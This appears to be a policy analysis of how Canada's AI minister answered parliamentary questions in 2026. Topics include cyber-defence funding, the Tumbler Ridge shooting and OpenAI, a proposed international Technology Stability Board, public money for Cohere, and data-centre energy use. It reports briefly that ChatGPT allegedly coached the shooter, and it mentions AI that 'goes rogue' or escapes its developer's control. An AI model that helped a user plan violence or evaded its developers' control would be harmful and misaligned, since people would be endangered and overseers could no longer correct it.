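Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, raised cyberattacks again when the industry committee questioned Solomon on 15 June. She said the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, had warned that AI was transforming the threat. She also said experts considered an attack on critical infrastructure the most likely and immediate danger Canada faced, and gave the example of an attack on a power grid in midwinter. She was surprised that cybersecurity was not one of the pillars of the new AI strategy.

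Solomon replied that the strategy doubled the safety institute's budget. He also listed the government's firewalls, antivirus tools and private networks, and said that sovereign infrastructure was itself a protection. Dancho answered that AI safety and cyber-defence are different work. The institute evaluates models and studies things like deepfakes. She said that even if its budget counted as cyber-defence money, it came to $50 million of the strategy's $2.3 billion, or about 2%. She asked for a funding stream specific to cyber-defence, then for one to train cyber-defence talent.

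Both times Solomon referred her to the defence industrial strategy, a separate plan that he said makes major investments in the country's cybersecurity organizations. In the House of Commons' *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2026), he gave no amount and named no program for training people. His answer implies that the AI strategy has no such funding, though he didn't say so.

It is reasonable to pay for cyber-defence through the agencies that do it, and a second funding stream under the AI minister could have caused confusion about who was in charge. Dancho's 2% is also a poor measure of what Canada spends on cyber-defence, since it leaves out the defence budget and counts an institute that she said does other work. But she was right that the AI strategy covers the technology's benefits in much more detail than its use in attacks. Solomon could have answered her with a dollar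 figure from the defence strategy.

Solomon and Dancho both cited $50 million, but they meant different money. In February, Solomon was describing what the government had already invested in the institute, which it launched in 2024. In June, Dancho was referring to another $50 million in the new strategy. The total of about $100 million is still a seventh the size of the $700 million fund for computing power.

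Solomon had a more concrete answer on Mythos, a powerful language model from Anthropic that had raised fears about cybersecurity. Anthropic gives selected governments and organizations access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing. In April, when Solomon appeared before the whole Senate, a senator had asked whether he had talked to Anthropic about including Canadian agencies so that they could test their own systems. According to the Senate of Canada transcript, he replied that his staff had met the company the night before and that he had met its senior leaders that morning. He called the talks productive but did not say that Canada had been included.

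By June, Solomon could tell Dancho, "We have access, and we are part of project glasswing." He added that he was in close touch with his American counterparts. He broke off before explaining which infrastructure the access would protect, and Dancho, who was nearly out of time, did not ask which agencies had it. Still, this is a rare case in which a senator or MP asked Solomon for something specific about AI risk and he could report two months later that it had happened.

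In her final appeal, Dancho urged Solomon to make cybersecurity a main pillar if he ever revised the strategy. He replied that investment in sovereign AI was how Canada would keep control of its systems. But the most useful defence he had described depends on an American company's decision to give Canada access, and a Canadian data centre would not replace it. At the same meeting, Solomon called the Canadian AI company Cohere a legitimate competitor to any other large language model, but he did not suggest that its models could do what Canada wanted Mythos for.

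### What Solomon asked of OpenAI

Five days after Solomon's hour at the ethics committee, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, in June, but had not told the police. The company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, so the activity fell short of its threshold for doing so, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026).

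Solomon called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa and met them on the evening of 24 February. The next morning he told reporters that there had been "of course a failure" (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). He then planned to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other AI companies operating in Canada. *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols after Tumbler Ridge* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted a consistent approach to deciding when to alert police, working with local authorities, and protecting young people. The April meeting with Anthropic was one of these meetings, and he told senators that he had also asked Anthropic about its safety protocols and how it escalates warning signs.

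In committee, the question came from his own side. Parm Bains, a Liberal from British Columbia, asked him on 15 June about accountability after Tumbler Ridge. Solomon said he had demanded that OpenAI:

- work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute to review past incidents and make sure the company had passed them to police;
- deal directly with local Canadian police, instead of only with American law enforcement;
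- have mental health experts involved.

He said the institute was still working on its assessment. He did not say which of the demands OpenAI had met, and Bains gave the rest of his time to a colleague. No opposition member at that meeting asked about OpenAI.

The review of past cases was the most useful demand, since it might uncover other people the company had banned but never reported. It doesn't settle when companies should have to report a user to police. If they have to report every disturbing conversation, police will receive a flood of messages from people who are writing fiction or are in distress and would harm nobody, and some of those people will stop confiding in anyone. But reporting only imminent plans will miss cases like this one. Solomon told Bains that the safe social media act would put legal duties on chatbots, but he didn't say what he thought a company should have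 to report.

There is no known exchange between Solomon and the opposition about OpenAI in Question Period in the spring after the shooting. On 24 March, six weeks after it, the Conservatives concentrated on foreign students, tariffs and the federal pay system. Solomon answered a Conservative question about car production that day by calling the opposition's plan nostalgic and naming two parts makers he had visited, according to the House of Commons debates.

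Senators took it up sooner. On 11 March, a month after the shooting, Katherine Hay raised AI regulation with Senator Moreau, the government's representative, who answers for every department. According to the Senate of Canada record, she said the meeting with OpenAI had revealed "a troubling pattern that probably surprises no one". But senators had to wait until 14 April to question Solomon himself.

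### The chat logs and Carney's promise

In September, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published details of the shooter's alleged conversations with ChatGPT. Until then, the argument in Ottawa had been about the company not disclosing a warning sign it had noticed. The details suggested that the chatbot had coached the shooter, which would mean that the product had failed as well as the staff who reviewed the account.

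Solomon's office said he had not previously known of the specific conversations, and that the report raised serious questions about OpenAI's response to warning signs (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). There may be good reasons he did not know. The logs could be evidence in a police investigation, and a minister has no general right to read private messages. The safety institute may also have seen more than he did. Even so, seven months after he summoned OpenAI, Solomon was learning from a magazine what ChatGPT had allegedly said. This suggests that a review depends heavily on what the company chooses to share when no law requires it to share anything.

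Four days later, on 29 September, Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that Carney might have meant the digital safety bill already before Parliament or something new. He seems to have meant the existing bill, the safe social media act, because no separate AI safety bill is known to have followed by early December. If so, he was promising only to continue with a bill from June. Its chatbot duties are relevant to Tumbler Ridge, but it was not written to deal with a frontier model that escapes its developer's control.

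### An international board

Solomon spent more of the autumn pursuing an international answer. The idea had come up at the G7 summit in June, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the proposal, but the leaders' lunch produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

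In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". Solomon responded that the government was following the situation closely and that solutions existed (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). Two weeks later, he spoke with his G7 counterparts about setting up an AI safety organization (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Carney had already raised the idea with other leaders.

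By November the proposal had a name, the Technology Stability Board. Solomon told Jäger that countries would use it to cooperate on model testing, evaluation and release, and on incident reporting. It is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies to watch for dangers to the financial system and agree on standards. Its decisions aren't legally binding, and it relies on its members to put the standards into their own law.

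Governments could set up a board much faster than they could negotiate a treaty, and countries that would never sign a ban might still agree to exchange test results. The board could also do some of the monitoring that Alfour wanted. But it would depend on its members' national laws, and Canada has no such law for frontier developers. Canada would be asking other governments to share information that it cannot require companies to provide at home.

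On 3 December, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that the board needed to be set up very quickly because the matter was urgent, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026). This was a clear change from 5 February, when Thériault asked about an international structure and Solomon didn't respond to that part of the question. It was also a change from 15 June, when Gabriel Ste-Marie pointed out that Canada had sponsored a United Nations draft resolution on AI in 2024 and asked why the strategy didn't mention a treaty. Solomon responded by talking about technology alliances, and his main example was Cohere's merger with a German company.

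His description of the danger also changed. In February he had stressed that experts disagreed. On 10 November he raised the "alignment problem" himself, describing it as AI that people expect to do one thing but that "goes rogue and does something else", and called it a real concern. He still began with existing rules, such as the approval an AI medical device needs before sale, but he distinguished these from frontier AI, where he acknowledged that matters were less settled.

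He moved much less on domestic law. When he listed Canada's responses to rogue AI in November, he started with his privacy bill, which would give people the right to delete deepfakes and stop surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses personal data to set what each customer pays. These rights would help consumers but have almost nothing to do with alignment. The relevant item on his list was the safety institute, with its extra $50 million and its partnership with the United Kingdom on alignment.

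He also came closer to answering Thériault's question about a pause. When Jäger asked whether Canada should slow down its adoption of AI, Solomon said that to solve the alignment problem, "you've got to build better AI". His example was Bengio's project to develop AI that by design cannot go rogue, in which Canada and Germany have invested $150 million. This is a sound argument for funding Bengio, because someone has to do the research, but it is incomplete as an argument against a pause. A government could pay for Bengio's work and still want the largest companies to stop scaling up systems they don't understand until that work succeeds. Solomon has not said why Canada shouldn't ask for both, and no House committee is known to have had him back since June to ask him.

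## Public money for Cohere and the cost of data centres

Solomon's usual example of sovereign AI in practice is Cohere, a Toronto company that former Google researchers founded in 2019. It builds large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and sells them to organizations rather than to the general public. Its backers include the American firms Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle, as well as the Canadian public bodies PSP Investments and Export Development Canada, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*.

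### The $240 million and CoreWeave

Solomon inherited the first large federal award to Cohere. Chrystia Freeland, then finance minister, announced it on 6 December 2024, and the government finalized it on 20 March 2025, eight weeks before he took office. Cohere had been training its models on American infrastructure because it could not get enough computing power in Canada. Ottawa agreed to pay up to $240 million of a $725 million project in which Cohere would buy computing power at a new Canadian data centre. The money came from a $700 million program for building data centres, separate from the fund that subsidizes computing power for smaller firms.

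Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company from New Jersey, would build the centre, with Cohere as the anchor tenant.

On 5 February Michael Cooper, a Conservative on the ethics committee, asked Solomon whether the government had known beforehand that the money was going "straight into the pockets" of a US company. Solomon said he was proud of the investment and began listing the countries that have large language model companies. When Cooper asked again for a yes or no, Solomon said the investment was in a Canadian company with Canadian jobs and Canadian intellectual property.

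Cooper then answered yes himself, citing a December 2024 *Globe and Mail* article in which a department official said CoreWeave was part of the process and the government had seen an opportunity to act quickly. Solomon replied that telling companies how to do business was "the job of the CEOs". He does not answer yes or no in the transcript of the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics.

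CoreWeave's role was known from the day of Freeland's announcement, but Ottawa didn't advertise it. Decoder.ca's *Canada Invests $240M in Cohere's AI Data Centre Initiative* (2024), a short news item from that day, names CoreWeave as the builder. By the time the government finalized the award, a senior official was discussing CoreWeave's role with Hemmadi. Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024) refers only to Cohere's "strategic partners", and the Government of Canada (2025) release on the final award doesn't mention CoreWeave either. Solomon's own department, ISED, is now open about the company's role. Its *Strategic Response Fund* statement describes a facility in Cambridge, Ontario, "built and operated by CoreWeave".

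Cooper overstated his case. He called the award a handout to CoreWeave with no strings attached, but Cohere gets computing power in return for its payments, much as a subsidized factory might buy foreign machines. The government had also negotiated the project's scope and obtained assurances that the centre would open in 2025. Solomon was also wrong to say of Cohere that "they built a data centre here in Canada", since Cohere is a tenant there.

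Cooper also asked why the government hadn't required a Canadian builder and operator. He pointed to eStruxture, a Canadian company that he said had built and operated 14 data centres. Solomon called eStruxture and another firm, Denvr, great Canadian companies, but Cooper cut him off as he started to describe how the government could support them.

The official who spoke to Hemmadi had defended the deal more fully a year earlier, saying that Cohere was the only Canadian AI firm large enough to justify a cloud company building a new data centre in the country, and that the deal was therefore a chance to attract foreign investment. Cohere chose the operator, and a co-founder, Nick Frosst, said it had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. The official also expected the deal to be a one-off, with later funding going mostly to projects in which Canadian firms supply the computing power.

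That's a respectable economic case for the award, but a weaker one for funding it from a program with "sovereign" in its name. Solomon's principle that ministers shouldn't run companies doesn't rule out conditions, because a government paying a third of the cost can set them without running anything. Three days earlier, he had told Baldinelli at the science committee that the government's agreements with four quantum computing companies had standard terms against a change of ownership or location.

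Baldinelli asked whether those companies, which can get up to $23 million each, could spend the money on an American contractor as Cohere had. Schaan pointed to clauses on location and intellectual property and said the money was for the companies' own capabilities, but he didn't rule out such spending.

The government has since moved toward Cooper's condition, at least as a preference. In June Solomon said he wanted Canadian companies to build the data centres that Ottawa supports, and the first partner he named was Telus. He also read the industry committee a quotation from eStruxture's chief executive praising the new strategy.

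### The memorandum and open procurement

Cohere may also become a large supplier to the government. It has signed a memorandum of understanding with Ottawa about using its AI to make federal departments more efficient. On 2 February Baldinelli asked Solomon whether departments would hold an open competition, or whether Cohere would study the government's needs and then report that Cohere could meet them. Solomon said the company was going through "the exact, proper channels" and that the government should buy Canadian. Baldinelli asked whether the government had legally engaged Cohere, and the chair called time. Later in the hour, Solomon told another member that all procurement would go through the two departments that normally handle it.

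Schaan was clearer once the minister had left. According to the transcript of the Standing Committee on Science and Research, he said that:

- the memorandum is not a public document;
- it is not a contract, and the government is not paying Cohere under it;
- a second Canadian company, Coveo, has one too;
- any department that wants to buy from either company has to use its normal purchasing process.

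He also called the memorandum a "signalling mechanism" that shows other departments how much the government values the company. Baldinelli complained that nobody watching at home would understand this.

According to Schaan, the memorandum doesn't bypass procurement. But it could still give Cohere an advantage in a competition. An official choosing between Cohere and a rival would know that two ministers had signed a document about Cohere's strategic value, and the rival couldn't read it. Publishing the memorandum would have been an easy way to answer Baldinelli.

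On 29 October 2026 Carney announced that the government would buy up to $1.6 billion of shares in Cohere, alongside private investors including Nvidia, Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, presented the purchase as a commercial investment. The sum is more than six times the $240 million CoreWeave award, which ISED describes as a contribution to a project. As a shareholder, Ottawa will profit if Cohere's sales rise, while its departments decide whether to buy from Cohere and its regulators decide whether Cohere has followed the rules. Other governments that own companies they also regulate usually keep those jobs apart. No committee is known to have asked Solomon how he would keep them apart for Cohere.

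### Four countries and a German merger

Solomon told all three House committees in 2026 that only four countries have large language models: the United States, China, France and Canada. He uses this to justify public support for Cohere.

The claim is false if taken literally. The United Arab Emirates has produced the Falcon models, and Israel's AI21 Labs has produced the Jamba models. Aleph Alpha, the German company that Cohere is merging with, has also built language models. Solomon repeated the claim to the industry committee moments after praising that merger. Fortune (2026) listed Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the Emirates among the countries trying to build their own AI systems.

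Solomon's claim would have been defensible if he had limited it to "leading" AI labs. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, called Cohere and France's Mistral the only leading AI labs based outside the United States and China. The narrower claim would still have given him a good reason to want to keep Cohere in Canada.

Solomon gives his own diplomacy part of the credit for the merger. On 14 February he and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes it as a way for trusted partners to cooperate on advanced technologies. Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to merge ten weeks later, with €500 million in financing from the Schwarz Group, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign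 AI for the World* (2026). In June Solomon said the alliance had "already led to" the merger. The timing is consistent with his claim but doesn't show how much the alliance contributed.

He also talked as though the merger had already happened. The companies signed a definitive agreement only on 16 September, when Cohere said the deal still needed regulatory approval. Riehl reported that it was due to close later in the year.

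The combined company will have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, which complicates Solomon's defence to Cooper that Cohere has its headquarters in Canada. More customers and researchers in Europe could make Cohere stronger, and a strong company with two headquarters may benefit Canada more than a weak one based only in Canada. But future decisions about where to put jobs and research will also involve German interests. The federal stake may be partly a response to this. Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*, reported that Cohere had promised to stay Canadian, in a financing round that it says could reach $7 billion. The value of that promise depends on what "Canadian" means for a company with two headquarters, and on what Ottawa could do if Cohere broke it.

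### The CLOUD Act and the tests of "sovereign"

On 15 June, Kelly DeRidder asked how Solomon would govern Canadians' data if Canada had no sovereign cloud and the data therefore fell under the US CLOUD Act. That 2018 law lets US authorities, with a warrant or similar order, demand data that companies under US jurisdiction control, even when the data is stored in another country.

Solomon referred her to his new privacy bill and the privacy impact assessments it requires for data sent abroad. He didn't mention the CLOUD Act.

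Solomon's answer doesn't address the question. An assessment is useful if it leads a company to notice the risk and choose a different supplier, but it can't cancel an American court order. He also recast the question as one about data that crosses the border, when the CLOUD Act can apply to data that never leaves Ontario, such as data stored at CoreWeave's centre in Cambridge. How exposed CoreWeave's customers are depends on whether the company can read what they store there. If the customers hold the only encryption keys, an order to CoreWeave would produce little usable data.

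Solomon knows about the issue. Earlier in the same meeting, he told Liberal member Dominique O'Rourke that sensitive data should not be "subject to the coercion of other laws", and that Canada needed its own infrastructure for this reason. He could have built on that in his answer to DeRidder by telling her that the privacy bill doesn't solve the problem, that Canadian-run data centres are meant to, and what government departments should do with sensitive data until the centres open.

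Solomon uses "sovereign" to mean several different things in his answers, and the Cambridge data centre fits some of them better than others. It is on Canadian soil and lets a Canadian company train models at home. But an American company built and operates it, American law may apply to it, and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the centre's chips would come from Nvidia. ISED expects the project to reduce "reliance on foreign infrastructure", which is true if "foreign" means located abroad but doubtful if it means controlled from abroad.

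No Canadian project could pass every test. Schaan told the ethics committee that a country like Canada can't have the whole AI supply chain, since the top chip makers are in the United States and Taiwan. He preferred the term "strategic autonomy", which he said Canada could build through data centres, research, and companies strong in fields like health care and energy. I find this more useful than Solomon's version, because the government then has to say which dependencies it will accept. Buying American chips leaves Canada exposed if Washington restricts exports. Using an American operator also puts the data at risk, and Canada has companies that could do the job instead.

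### Power supply and household bills

More Canadian data centres will need more Canadian electricity. In February Baldinelli told Solomon that a single centre could use 300 megawatts, as much as one of the small nuclear reactors going up at Darlington, Ontario, produces. Members and the minister gave these other figures in the February hearings:

| Item | Megawatts | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
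| QScale's data centre in Lévis, Quebec | 140 to 170 | Solomon |
| Power that British Columbia released | about 300 | Solomon |
| Power that Alberta released for data centres | 1,200 | Solomon |
| Ontario's grid now | 42,000 | Baldinelli |
| A clean Ontario grid in 2050 | 88,000 | Baldinelli |

Alberta's release would therefore supply about four centres of the size Baldinelli described. One would use less than 1% of Ontario's current capacity, but a dozen would use almost 9%. Baldinelli added that Ontario's expansion would cost $400 billion and need six times the 14,000 people now working in the field. Most of that expansion would be needed even without AI, because the study he cited was about moving the province to clean power.

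Solomon replied that Ottawa was investing $2 billion in the new nuclear project at Darlington, which he said would generate 3,500 megawatts. He seems to have confused it with the existing Darlington station, which produces about that much. The four 300-megawatt reactors planned for the new site would produce 1,200 megawatts.

Gabriel Hardy, a Quebec Conservative, asked about cost on 5 February. He said that energy demand was rising by about 30% a year, mainly because of data centres, and would double by 2030. Those numbers make sense only for the data centres' own consumption, because total demand grows much more slowly. He had better evidence from the gas distributor Énergir, which had told him the day before that it was already struggling to heat homes during cold spells. Hardy said that if demand rises and supply doesn't, the price goes up and someone has to pay, and he asked what Solomon's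 strategy was.

Solomon's main answer to both men was that provinces and their regulators allocate power and set rates. He said some experts put AI at 2% of energy needs, that Ottawa was investing in new grids, and that some provinces would have data centres bring their own power instead of drawing on the public supply. He said he was "mindful" that ratepayers should not have to pay for any of this.

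Solomon is right about jurisdiction, and it matters for household bills. A provincial regulator can make a data centre pay for the power plants and lines it needs, which mostly protects other customers, or spread those costs over everyone, so that households subsidize the data centre. Solomon can't make that choice for a province, so his assurance about ratepayers was a hope, not a commitment. The 2% figure is a national average, so it doesn't help much in judging the effect of a 300-megawatt data centre on a nearby town.

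But his government is encouraging companies to build these centres and paying for some of them, which adds to the demand that provinces then have to meet. It could refuse to fund any centre whose costs would fall on households. In June Solomon came closer to this position.

### Disclosure of energy and water use

Michael Guglielmin asked the most specific question about data centres on 15 June. He cited an Angus Reid poll in which 68% of Canadians opposed having a large one near their homes. He said that companies promise not to use too much power or water, but that the committee had heard Canada does not require them to disclose their use of either. Guglielmin asked whether Solomon would consider requiring disclosure.

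Solomon said Guglielmin was asking "exactly the right question about transparency". He repeated that provinces allocate power, then said the federal government had criteria for the data centres it would support. His example was a partnership with Telus for three centres in British Columbia. He said they would run on hydroelectricity, reuse water in a closed loop, and warm 150,000 homes with their waste heat. He told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the project was transparent, but he did not commit to mandatory disclosure for the Telus centres or any others.

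The Telus plans sound good, and reusing heat on that scale would benefit the province. But cooling without evaporating water often takes more electricity, so residents need published figures for both water and electricity use to judge a centre.

Provincial control of electricity doesn't explain why Ottawa couldn't require data centres to disclose how much power they use. The federal government already makes large industrial facilities report their greenhouse gas emissions, and requiring a centre to report its power use wouldn't involve deciding who gets power. A province might still object, or a company might argue that the figures would help its competitors, but Solomon made neither argument.

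Liberal members hear the same worries from voters. Doly Begum told him at that meeting that a proposed expansion of the Stack data centre in her Toronto riding had raised concerns about electricity, water and land. Solomon told her that the government had launched its plan to double the electricity grid by 2050 before the AI strategy "for a reason", and described the Telus features again. He didn't say whether any federal condition would apply to Stack.

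ISED assessed the environmental effects of the $240 million Cohere project and acknowledged that the company's demand for computing power could increase energy and water use. It also said that public concern about the environmental footprint underscored "the need for transparency". Disclosure was voluntary, however, and ISED's public statement gives no figure for electricity or water use.

Companies are also planning much larger centres. In October, The Logic identified Anthropic as the client for a $10 billion data centre EverWind is developing in Nova Scotia. The criteria Solomon described to Guglielmin apply to federally supported projects, so a company that builds with private money alone would not have to meet them.
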